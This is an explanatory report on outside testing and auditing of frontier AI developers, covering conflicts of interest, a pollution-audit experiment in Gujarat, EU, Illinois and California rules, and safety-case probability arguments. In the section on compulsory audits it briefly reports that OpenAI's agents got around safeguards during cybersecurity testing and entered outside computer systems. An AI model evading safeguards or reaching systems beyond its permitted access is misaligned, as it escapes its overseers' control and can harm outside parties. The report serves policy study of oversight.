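In 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, published AEF-1, a standard that sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics under evaluation. It recommends that they receive, where relevant, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), information about training, the developer's own test results and known weaknesses. If customers can train the model further, evaluators should be able to do so too.

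Evaluators can cite the AEF-1 standard when they negotiate with developers, which could save both sides from arguing over terms each time. But Charnock and colleagues note that the standard doesn't specify when each type of access is necessary. A developer and an evaluator could disagree about whether black-box access was "sufficient" for the 12% example and both cite AEF-1.

METR contributed to the standard, so organisations that want access helped write the rules on how much they should get. This gives them a reason to ask for more than they need. That is less worrying for safety than a standard written by developers who want to give less, but unnecessary access still increases the risk of leaks.

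### Payment by the company under examination

OpenAI offers to pay all its third-party assessors, in money, free use of its models or both, though some decline. It says no payment is "contingent on the results". This rules out a bonus for a good report, but an assessor may still hope for another contract. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million a year and expects to keep a client for five years. A harsh first report doesn't affect that year's fee, but it may cost the auditor the next $4 million.

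Payment threatens independence most in third-party audits, because they are expensive and companies buy them repeatedly. Being paid by the company gives the auditor an incentive to find that it complied.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations, and it refuses any made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. But it accepts access and a significant amount of free model use from developers, which it needs for its research and evaluations. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose any that remain in its assessments of companies.

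Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out the opposite policy. Apollo generally asks the organisations that commission its work to pay the market price, and argues that a healthy evaluation industry has to pay its evaluators. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. Apart from those contracts, it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

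METR's policy removes more of the conflict of interest, but it would be hard to extend to a whole industry. If every large developer had a yearly audit, donors would be covering a routine business cost for some of the world's richest companies. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, call philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for the purpose.

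### The company's choice of examiner

A company that chooses its own reviewer can bias the result even if every candidate is honest. Suppose each of five reviewers independently has a 30% chance of accepting a borderline safety argument. A company that could ask them in turn and publish the first favourable opinion would get one 83% of the time.

This conflict pushes the published verdict in the company's favour. It threatens external review most, because competent reviewers can disagree about how convincing an argument is. Strict criteria leave an auditor less room to be lenient, though a company can still seek out one who doesn't look hard for problems. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

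### Approval before publication

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. The assessors may use their findings for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial, discloses no confidential information, and has OpenAI's prior written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything an assessor creates or discovers by using those models.

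"Unreleased" applies to individual versions of a model. Read literally, the contract therefore keeps findings about a helpful-only version confidential even after OpenAI has released the version with safeguards, unless OpenAI agrees to publication. Helpful-only versions often provide the best evidence of dangerous skills.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular published after such a review. So OpenAI does approve publications, including some on sensitive subjects. But the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI to those two grounds for refusal, and readers can't tell how many reports went unpublished.

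A company's right to approve publication is especially harmful to reproduction. The company can't easily reword a failed rerun, but it may be able to block its publication. If ten teams rerun a test, four get a different result, and the company blocks those four, readers will see six confirmations and no failures. METR's agreements for its *Frontier Risk Report* gave companies no veto over the public text, though companies could still leave the project silently.

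### Dependence on continued access

An organisation that takes no money from AI developers can still fear losing access to their unreleased models and internal data, as METR's caution in its *Frontier Risk Report* showed. METR could do far less of its work without that access.

External validation is the form most exposed to the developer's influence when it relies on usage records that only the developer holds. Researchers may avoid questions that could lead the developer to cut off access, or describe bad results more gently. The hospital teams that tested Epic's sepsis model faced much less of this pressure because they used their own patient records.

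### Staff who change sides

Many people learn to test advanced models by working for the companies that build them. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees may still own shares they cannot yet sell, and that assessors may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Both give assessors a reason to favour the company, although a former employee who left on bad terms might be biased against it.

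Financial and career ties to a company affect external review most, because the verdict depends largely on the reviewer's personal judgement. A reviewer who hopes to join the company next year may call a significant problem minor, and nobody could prove that this hope influenced the verdict. Apollo excludes staff from evaluations of organisations in which they have a financial interest. This rule covers shares but not possible future jobs.

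### Shared funders

Funders can influence results by deciding which questions people study. This mainly threatens external validation, because whoever pays for a new test can affect what it measures and who sees it first, as OpenAI did when it paid for FrontierMath. An AI company would usually prefer a reassuring result, while a donor worried about AI might be more impressed by an alarming one.

METR says part of its mission is to find evidence about AI risks so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes, which gives it some reason to find danger. But it has repeatedly agreed in its published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports that the risk was low, so any such bias hasn't determined its conclusions.

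Agreement between examiners is also weaker evidence when they share a funder. The UK's AISI, for instance, is one of METR's donors. If both reached the same verdict on a model, they would have used different staff and methods, but they wouldn't be entirely independent sources.

### Rivalry

A competitor often has the skill and equipment that other outsiders lack, which is one attraction of the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025. But a competitor also gains if the other company looks bad. This conflict of interest matters most in reproduction, where a careless set-up is enough to make a rival's impressive score seem false. When companies test each other's models, each may instead be too lenient, because it knows the other is testing its models and will soon publish the results.

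### An experiment with pollution auditors

Economists changed several of these incentives at once in the Indian state of Gujarat and measured the effect. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire and pay a private firm for a yearly environmental audit. The auditors seemed well qualified, as each team of four needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the regulator recertified it every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence.

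Yet many factories paid less for an audit than the required measurements would have cost, which suggested that some auditors weren't taking them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions over two years. They randomly assigned 233 to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

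- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees (about $900) in the first year, compared with an average market price of about 24,000.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the repeats.

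Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories under the old system, where auditors didn't expect them to check. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors had placed 73% of the factories in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. Across all pollutants, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed compliance.

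The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the factories in the reformed group. This is strong evidence that the old reports were false because of the auditors' incentives, not a lack of skill.

Factories in the reformed group also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly. Some false reporting continued under the reform, with auditors putting 39% of the particle readings in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

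### How far the experiment carries over to AI

The factories were in much the same position as an AI developer that hires its own auditor. They chose and paid the auditor, had a numerical limit to stay under, and knew that outsiders couldn't easily see the true figure. The experiment shows that degrees, licences and rotation may fail to keep auditors honest when their income depends on pleasing the client.

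Duflo and colleagues' study of auditors in Gujarat is a poor guide to the size of the problem in AI. They warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. Those auditors sold a cheap, routine service, and the regulator barely read their reports. METR and Apollo publish under their own names for readers who look for mistakes, so they have more to lose from a false report.

The reform also relied on someone being able to measure the same chimney again. The equivalent for an AI test is to rescore saved answers or run the tasks again, so the experiment is most relevant to reproduction and to the parts of an audit that check recorded facts. When a reviewer judges an argument to be weak, there is no correct value to compare that opinion with, so the reviewer's pay can't be adjusted for accuracy.

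Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory or cut off its electricity, so factories had reason to respond to truthful reports. A developer that has volunteered for an assessment may face no penalty for a bad result. Better incentives for the examiner might therefore make the reports more truthful without making the models safer.

### Remedies and their costs

The researchers introduced the parts of the reform together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The part with the best separate evidence is paying auditors for accuracy, since the pollution levels they reported jumped when those payments began, but that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. For instance, a generous fixed fee does little good if a factory can still choose a lenient auditor and secretly pay extra.

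Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies pay into a common fund. An independent non-profit would run the fund and choose and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues' cost estimates imply that $10 million would pay for 16 to 33 audits at the lowest assurance level, or at most ten at the next.

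The fund would prevent a company from dismissing an auditor over a harsh report. But the companies would still supply most of the money, and could pay less if they disliked the results. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, provide the initial funding. A single fund would also be the main customer for every assessor, so an assessor that fell into a dispute with the fund's managers might struggle to find other work.

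**Random assignment** would stop companies from shopping for a lenient examiner, provided that several examiners can do the job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three teams in the world can test a certain biological risk well, and one of them used to work for the developer, only two independent teams are left to choose from. A newly assigned team also has to learn how the company works and satisfy its security staff. Rotation, which Koivula and Tlaie recommend, means repeating this work each time the team changes.

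Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. This could screen out firms that lack the necessary skills and help buyers who can't judge an auditor themselves. Accreditation does little to prevent dishonesty, as Gujarat's certified auditors showed. Strict entry rules could also keep out new firms while the field is short of examiners.

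**Oversight of auditors.** The AI equivalent of the repeat visits in Gujarat is to have a second team rescore a random sample of the saved answers. Suppose an auditor in the 12% example approved a result in which the grader had wrongly rejected 16 correct answers. A second team that carefully rescored 40 of the 200 answers, chosen at random, would have a 98% chance of finding at least one of the errors. The oversight body that Brundage and colleagues propose could order such checks, but it would need experts from the same small pool and would give more people access to company secrets.

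Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit roles, in either direction. The wait makes it harder for a company to reward a lenient auditor with a job. It also makes auditing a less attractive career, and someone who spends a year away from a leading developer may have outdated knowledge of how its models work.

A ban on everyone with ties to the industry would remove many of the people best able to spot a misleading test. An audit team could keep some of that expertise by letting people with ties advise on technical questions while colleagues without ties write the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial relationships. Disclosure takes little effort, but it leaves readers to guess how much a relationship mattered.

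Apollo's rule on financial interests is narrower than a ban and keeps more experts available. Taken literally, though, it would let a former OpenAI engineer who still owned OpenAI shares evaluate Anthropic.

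## What laws and codes require when they call for independent assessment

Since 2025, lawmakers and regulators have begun to require outside checks on AI developers, or to set rules for the people who do them. They use terms such as "evaluators", "audits" and "verification organizations", which do not reliably show which kind of check a developer must obtain. The European Union's code calls for outside testing, Illinois will require a yearly compliance audit, and California so far requires only that developers disclose what outsiders did.

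### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose AI (GPAI) models pose "systemic risk" (large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models). Companies can meet those duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), according to the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page. Signing the code is optional, and a company may show compliance by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. According to the overview, the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding access to a model or ordering its recall.

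A company that signs must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators can rerun the company's tests or use their own, and they do not have to judge the company's argument or inspect its conduct. The minimum requirement is therefore independent evaluation, which is distinct from external review, independent reproduction, third-party audit and external validation.

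Under one of the code's two exceptions, a company can skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which is usually one that has already been through the full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and the company must know of no difference that could materially increase the risk. The company can run these benchmarks itself, so a grading error that lowers the new model's scores could exempt the model from the outside evaluation that might have caught the error.

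The second exception applies if the company searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator. The code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the code does not specify how large that allowance must be.

Evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in testing models, and proper information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. "Independent external" means they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reach their conclusions free of its control. The code doesn't specify how large a fee would create financial dependence. Companies may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which makes it harder to train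 a later model on the test questions.

### Validity and reproducibility in Appendix 3

Appendix 3 of the code requires every evaluation, whether by the company or by outsiders, to have three properties.

- *Internal validity*: the results are as accurate as possible within the test setting and free of flaws in method that could undermine them. Evidence can include large enough samples, repeated runs and close inspection of the outputs.
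- *External validity*: the results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test.
- *Reproducibility*: the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, so that others can check or improve on them.

The code requires the company itself to ensure that its evaluations are reproducible and externally valid, but it doesn't require an outsider to confirm this. Its examples of acceptable evidence are also quite weak. A company may show external validity by documenting its test environment, how varied that environment is and how it differs from the real world, without finding out whether those differences change the result.

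The code accepts "successful peer reviews and/or reproductions by independent third parties" as evidence of reproducibility. An external review could count as evidence that a result is reproducible even if nobody has reproduced it. The company can instead send its data, code and methods securely to the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, or use public tools and standards.

The list does not name construct validity. A strict regulator could object that a trivia test's scores are a poor proxy for behaviour outside the test, but would have to read that objection into the definition of external validity. The code also uses "external validation" to mean outside reviews of a company's security, which it requires only if the company's own expertise is inadequate.

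The AI Office sees much more than the public does. Companies send it a Model Report, normally by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security law requires. The report contains the company's case for release, any available reports from outside evaluators, the reasons for choosing them, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Companies publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still describes these summaries as a significant improvement, because several companies had published no safety framework and many model cards left out safety tests entirely.

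### California's disclosure law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the protections against them. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

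SB 53 does not define "third-party evaluator" or require a company to use one. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that no outsiders took part. If outsiders did take part, the term would cover both a team that reran every test and a specialist who tried the model for an afternoon.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer could break this rule by announcing that outsiders had confirmed its 12% figure when they had only read its report. The rule gives companies a legal reason to describe outside checks accurately, but it doesn't require any.

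Singer, Bateman and colleagues analyse California's SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* (2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They read the law as relying on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. They also conclude that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", which is consistent with the law leaving the use of outside evaluators up to companies.

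### The yearly audit in Illinois

The governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 7 July 2026. The act copies much of California's SB 53 and adds an audit requirement. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* that neither California nor New York law has such a requirement. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley treats the requirement as a shift from transparency to verification.

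From 1 January 2028, a company above the $500 million threshold must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's section on safety frameworks. A company that crosses the threshold later has at least 90 days. The auditor reports whether the company "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, assesses the company's internal controls and signs the report. This is a third-party audit in the full sense because the act supplies criteria and requires evidence and a signed conclusion.

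Under the act, the company writes the framework, and the auditor checks whether the company published it, followed it and made the required disclosures. The same section bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A thorough auditor could take that ban as a reason to rescore the company's tests, but others might only confirm that the right documents exist. The act doesn't limit what a model may be able to do or set a standard for test quality. It requires "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't specify an assurance level.

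The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the audit's result. An individual auditor's conflict of interest does not disqualify the firm, but the report must list it.

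The act gives the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company published. The company may require the auditor to read material on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but would also make the auditor's work harder for anyone else to check later.

The Illinois act requires the company to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. State officials also receive a redacted copy, whereas the EU's AI Office receives nearly unredacted Model Reports. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first results may not appear until well after January 2028.

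The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level costs $1 million or more. A company that skipped its first audit might therefore pay no more in fines than such an audit would have cost, although it would also get bad publicity.

### Rules for auditors in California and a study in Virginia

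The Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, credited Illinois, California and Virginia in October 2026 with laying the groundwork for audits of frontier models (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). Of the three, only Illinois requires an audit.

California passed two acts in September 2026. One of them, *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks and in choosing the measures and methods for doing so. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but its pay may not depend on the result, and the company may not control its conclusions. The act expressly does not require developers to hire one. The enacted text and earlier drafts are available from CalMatters,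 a California news organisation.

The second act regulates auditors by requiring them to register with the same agency. Under the text in CalMatters' record of *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering from 1 January 2029. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. To register, auditors submit a description of their services, any certifications and their operating procedures, but they do not undergo an examination. The agency can remove auditors who break the rules.

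Registered auditors may not:

- audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence
- audit work they materially designed or carried out themselves
- assign anyone who held a responsible role in the audited subject matter at the company in the previous 12 months
- seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit

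An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have banned auditors from joining the company they audited for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, an auditor could start work there the day after the audit ended. The auditor's report must describe gaps in access and evidence, but it goes to the company, and the act doesn't require anyone to publish it.

In an earlier version of California's SB 813, a covered audit assessed whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. In the final version, it assesses the company's controls and processes instead. A model that fails a safety test could therefore pass a covered audit if the company's procedures were in order.

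Virginia's law requires the least. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), or HB 797, orders the commission to study whether a framework for IVOs would be feasible and to finish by 1 November 2026. The commission has to consider a licensing scheme only if it recommends such a framework. The Transparency Coalition overstates the act by describing it as an instruction to recommend licensing legislation.

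| Instrument | Word used | Form actually required | Who qualifies | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | "Independent external evaluators" | Independent evaluation; the company itself must ensure validity and reproducibility | Experts in the risk and in testing who do not depend on the company | A summary where necessary, not the evaluators' full reports |
| California SB 53 | "Third-party evaluators" | None, only disclosure | Not defined | How far outsiders were involved |
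| Illinois SB 315 | "Independent audit" | Third-party audit of legal compliance, every year | A competent auditor with frontier-safety experience and no financial interest | A summary and a redacted report |
| California SB 813 | "Independent verification organization" | None; the state designates auditors | Auditors who meet criteria due by 2028 | The criteria |
| California AB 1405 | "Covered AI audit" | None; the act regulates any third-party audits of controls | Registered auditors from 2029 | The register of auditors |
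| Virginia HB 797 | "Independent verification organization" | None, only a study | Not yet decided | No audit information |

The EU and Illinois let the company choose its own examiner. Under none of the texts are examiners assigned at random or paid from a common fund, which were two of the reforms in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

### The 12% model in Europe and Illinois

Suppose the developer of the 12% model has signed the European code, earns more than $500 million a year, has trained with enough computing power to fall under the Illinois act, and releases the model in February 2028.

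In Europe, a developer has to appoint evaluators who know the area of risk being assessed and give them suitable access to the model, normally for at least 20 business days. The evaluators might, for example, set a long, realistic project and find that the model fails to complete it. The developer sends the AI Office their report and its own case for release. If the evidence includes a 200-task test, the developer also sends five random samples from it.

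Those samples give the AI Office a small chance of catching a grading error. If the grader wrongly rejected 16 correct answers, five random samples would include at least one of them about 34% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it would need a reason to suspect a problem.

Illinois requires the developer to hire an auditor during 2028. If the developer's framework includes a commitment to set the 20% limit before testing, the auditor can check the dates. Without that commitment, the developer could have chosen the limit after seeing the score and still have followed its framework. The audit may also come months after the release.

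| Link in the safety claim | European code | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded result is correct | No outsider has to repeat or rescore the test | Unchecked, unless the auditor tests whether the published claim is misleading |
| The test measures the skill | The developer vouches for its test; the evaluators' project gives separate evidence about the skill | Unchecked |
| The result carries over to real use | The developer may document the differences; the evaluators' project gives some evidence about realistic tasks | Unchecked |
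| The company's practices are as described | The AI Office receives documents, but no outside audit is compulsory | Checked against the act and the developer's own framework |

A developer could comply fully with both regimes without having an outsider confirm that the model solved 24 of the 200 tasks.

### The case for compulsory audits

Supporters argue that companies should not assess their own safety. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, connects the California acts with OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had got around safeguards during cybersecurity testing and entered outside computer systems. If a company's own agents can behave in ways it did not expect, policymakers have reason to want an independent assessment. However, the incident supports outside testing more than the kind of audit these laws describe. A compliance audit could show whether the company followed its procedures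 and reported what happened, but it might not discover the behaviour.

The Center for Democracy and Technology expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise than internal review. A legal duty has an advantage over a voluntary scheme because it also covers companies that would not volunteer because they expect a bad result.

The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors with the accountants who check large companies' books and stake their reputations on the result. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. The example also counts against relying on reputation to keep auditors honest, since the firm approved the accounts despite the risk to its own. Financial auditors can at least work from accounting rules that most of their profession accepts.

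### Missing standards and scarce examiners

The lack of such rules was the main objection from business. According to Citizen Portal, a site that reports on government meetings, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a committee that an earlier draft of AB 1405 was "premature". Bennett argued that there were no objective standards for judging an AI auditor's quality, and that a register without them would encourage questionable audits and breed distrust. The Chamber represents companies that may have to pay for audits, but the wording of the final act partly supports its argument. Under the act, auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

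The lawmakers argue that registration and criteria will help standards develop. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of an early draft described the register as preparation in case the law later required audits. This order is sensible for California because it gives the state time to find out who the auditors are before it requires anyone to hire one. Illinois mandated audits first, and the first of them will begin on the date by which California must finish its criteria for IVOs.

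Too few people are qualified to do independent assessments, and the rules differ on what happens when a company can't find one. The European code lets the company proceed without an outside evaluator if a proper search fails. This is realistic, but a company could write its call for evaluators so narrowly that nobody suitable applies. The Illinois act has no such exception, so a company that can't find a good auditor has to hire a poor one or risk a penalty. In California, AB 1405's 12-month rule for former employees will further narrow the choice of auditors.

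The other fear is that weak early rules will last. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too soon may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. This could happen with audits if the first Illinois auditors check little beyond paperwork and later ones copy them. The template behind the Illinois law is also spreading. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the California, New York and Illinois laws are nearly identical apart from the audit, and that OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis of a de facto national standard.

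Some provisions reduce this danger. SB 813 requires California's agency to review its criteria regularly. Illinois auditors must describe their methods and the information they examined, so outsiders can compare a careful audit with a superficial one if little is redacted. But legislators removed a stronger safeguard from SB 813. According to a California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis, an earlier draft provided for a minimum set of standards for legal compliance and an advanced set to reward systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. Having both sets would have shown which systems had only met the minimum.

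Another early draft would have required courts to presume that certified developers had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final text, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Companies therefore have less reason to look for a lenient certifier, but also less reason to seek an audit while California doesn't require one.

### Proposals still to come

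The Center for Democracy and Technology's overview of US proposals in September 2026 covers federal and state bills, executive actions and industry plans. It warns that assessors will struggle to predict how people will use or misuse AI systems, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. A bill that simply requires "third-party assessment" would leave both problems to the assessor.

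The Transparency Coalition expects Virginia's legislature to consider in early 2027 whether to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), if the study reaches the conclusions the group hopes for. MLex sees California's acts as a first step towards mandatory audits in that state.

A federal law could replace much of this. Illinois's act lets companies follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead if the state agency designates it as a substitute. To qualify, the federal rules must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's on incident reporting and must require independent third-party audits of the company's risk assessments and incident reports. This audit requirement is in one respect stricter than the state's own, which covers compliance with the section on safety frameworks and does not expressly require an auditor to examine the risk assessments.

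## Why one form of check cannot stand in for another

Neither the European code nor the Illinois act requires outsiders to confirm a developer's safety claim. A developer that followed both could still truthfully announce that independent evaluators had tested its model and that a third party had audited the company, and many readers would mistake this for outside confirmation of the claim.

### The argument in five steps

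1. The developer's evidence supports its safety claim only if all four links hold: the recorded result is correct, the test measures the skill, the result carries over to real use, and the company's practices are as described.
2. Each form of outside check tests some of these links and leaves the others untested.
3. A pass gives little or no evidence about a link that nobody tested.
4. After a pass in one form, the untested links are therefore about as doubtful as before.
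5. A reader who takes "independently checked" to cover all four links is more confident than the evidence allows.

The first three steps are premises, and the last two follow from them.

The first premise is that the four links form a complementary argument, in which each piece of evidence covers a different part of the conclusion. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) distinguishes this from an alternative argument, in which each piece separately supports the whole conclusion, so some support remains if one piece fails. The links are complementary because an accurate count of correct answers does not make up for a test of trivia.

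A safety claim can still be true when the developer's argument for it fails. In its May 2026 review, METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. The argument above is about how much support a check adds to the developer's case, not whether the model is harmless.

Earlier cases support the second premise. A faithful rerun of FrontierMath would have repeated the errors in its problems, and a rerun of Epic's own analysis would probably have confirmed figures that did not hold at the University of Michigan. The third premise is harder to defend, because a pass on one link may be evidence about the company responsible for all of them.

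### A calculation with invented probabilities

If a well-informed reader gives the four links the probabilities in the first row of the table and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is the product of those probabilities. The other rows show how the probabilities change after different kinds of evidence, and what a careless reader might assume.

| Situation | Result correct | Test valid | Carries over to use | Practices as described | All four hold |
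|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any outside check | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| After a successful reproduction | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| After good evidence that the test is valid, with no reproduction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| What a reader assumes who credits every link | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The successful reproduction adds about two percentage points to the chance that no link is broken. The careless reader now puts the chance of a broken link at 4%, but it is 43%. Evidence about the test would have added ten points, because the test was much more in doubt. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes a method for building and judging safety arguments, calls confidence a "weakest link" phenomenon and recommends having about the same high confidence in every claim.

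A reproduction that removed all doubt about the count would multiply the total by 1/0.95, an increase of about 5%, whatever the other three probabilities were.

When an argument depends on many parts, each part must be very reliable. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the same arithmetic to part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They examined the claim that a company could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. The argument had seven components, and each needed a probability of about 99.3% to give 95% confidence in the claim. Each of the four links in the 12% example would need about 98.7% to give the same confidence.

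The method can be unfair to careful work, because a thorough safety case lists more separate claims, and an assessor who attaches a new doubt to each one will get a lower total. The assessor can avoid this by dividing the existing doubt among the claims instead of adding to it. For example, splitting the 0.80 for the test into two independent parts of about 0.89 each would leave the total at 0.55.

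### If the links are not independent

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the links are independent, and they probably aren't. A company with a skilled, well-funded testing team is likely both to record results correctly and to design good tests. Barrett and colleagues note a similar problem in their example, where several safety measures may share one team and budget.

However the links depend on each other, the chance that all four hold is between 0.45 and 0.80. The lower figure is 1 minus the sum of the doubts about each link (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.55). *Assurance 2.0* offers this "sum of doubts" as a cautious alternative to multiplying the probabilities. It doesn't require the links to be independent, because the chance that at least one fails can never exceed the sum of their separate chances of failing. Barrett and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write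 that it, like multiplication, assumes independence. The upper figure is the probability of the weakest link, because all four can't hold more often than that one does.

If the links are related, a successful reproduction gives some evidence about the other links. But the count was probably correct anyway, so proving it correct can raise the probability of a valid test from 0.80 to at most 0.84 (0.80/0.95). The probability that all four links hold cannot exceed 0.84 either, so the careless reader's 0.96 is unjustified however the links are related.

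The real effect is likely to be much smaller. Suppose half of all developers are careful and half are careless:

| Link | Careful developers | Careless developers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result correct | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Test valid | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Carries over to use | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Practices as described | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

If a reproduction shows that the count is correct, the developer is slightly more likely to be a careful one, and the probability that its test is valid rises from 80% to 80.4%. The change is small because even careless developers usually count correctly. A wrong count is stronger evidence, lowering the probability of a valid test to 72% and the probability that the company's practices are as described from 90% to 84%.

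Reproducibility can also conflict with validity. Multiple-choice trivia is much easier to grade than a realistic laboratory project, so a score that reproduces perfectly may be a little more likely to come from a poor test.

### Five reviewers and one record

Developers sometimes respond to doubts about a check by adding more reviewers, but this helps much less if they all work from the same material. Suppose a company's record of its practices points to the right conclusion 90% of the time, and each reviewer interprets it correctly 80% of the time. The table compares how often the majority is right when reviewers share this record and when each has a separate, equally reliable source.

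| Number of reviewers | All read the same record | Each has a separate source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 5 | 85% | 89% |
| 25 | 90% | More than 99% |

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each juror is right more often than not and the jurors' errors are independent, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) proved that when all jurors see the same evidence, the chance that the majority is right approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading as the jury grows. In their example, the wind carries an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. A larger jury would interpret the hair more reliably but would still convict the wrong person. In the journal version, Dietrich and List (2004) argue that many expert panels are in the same position.

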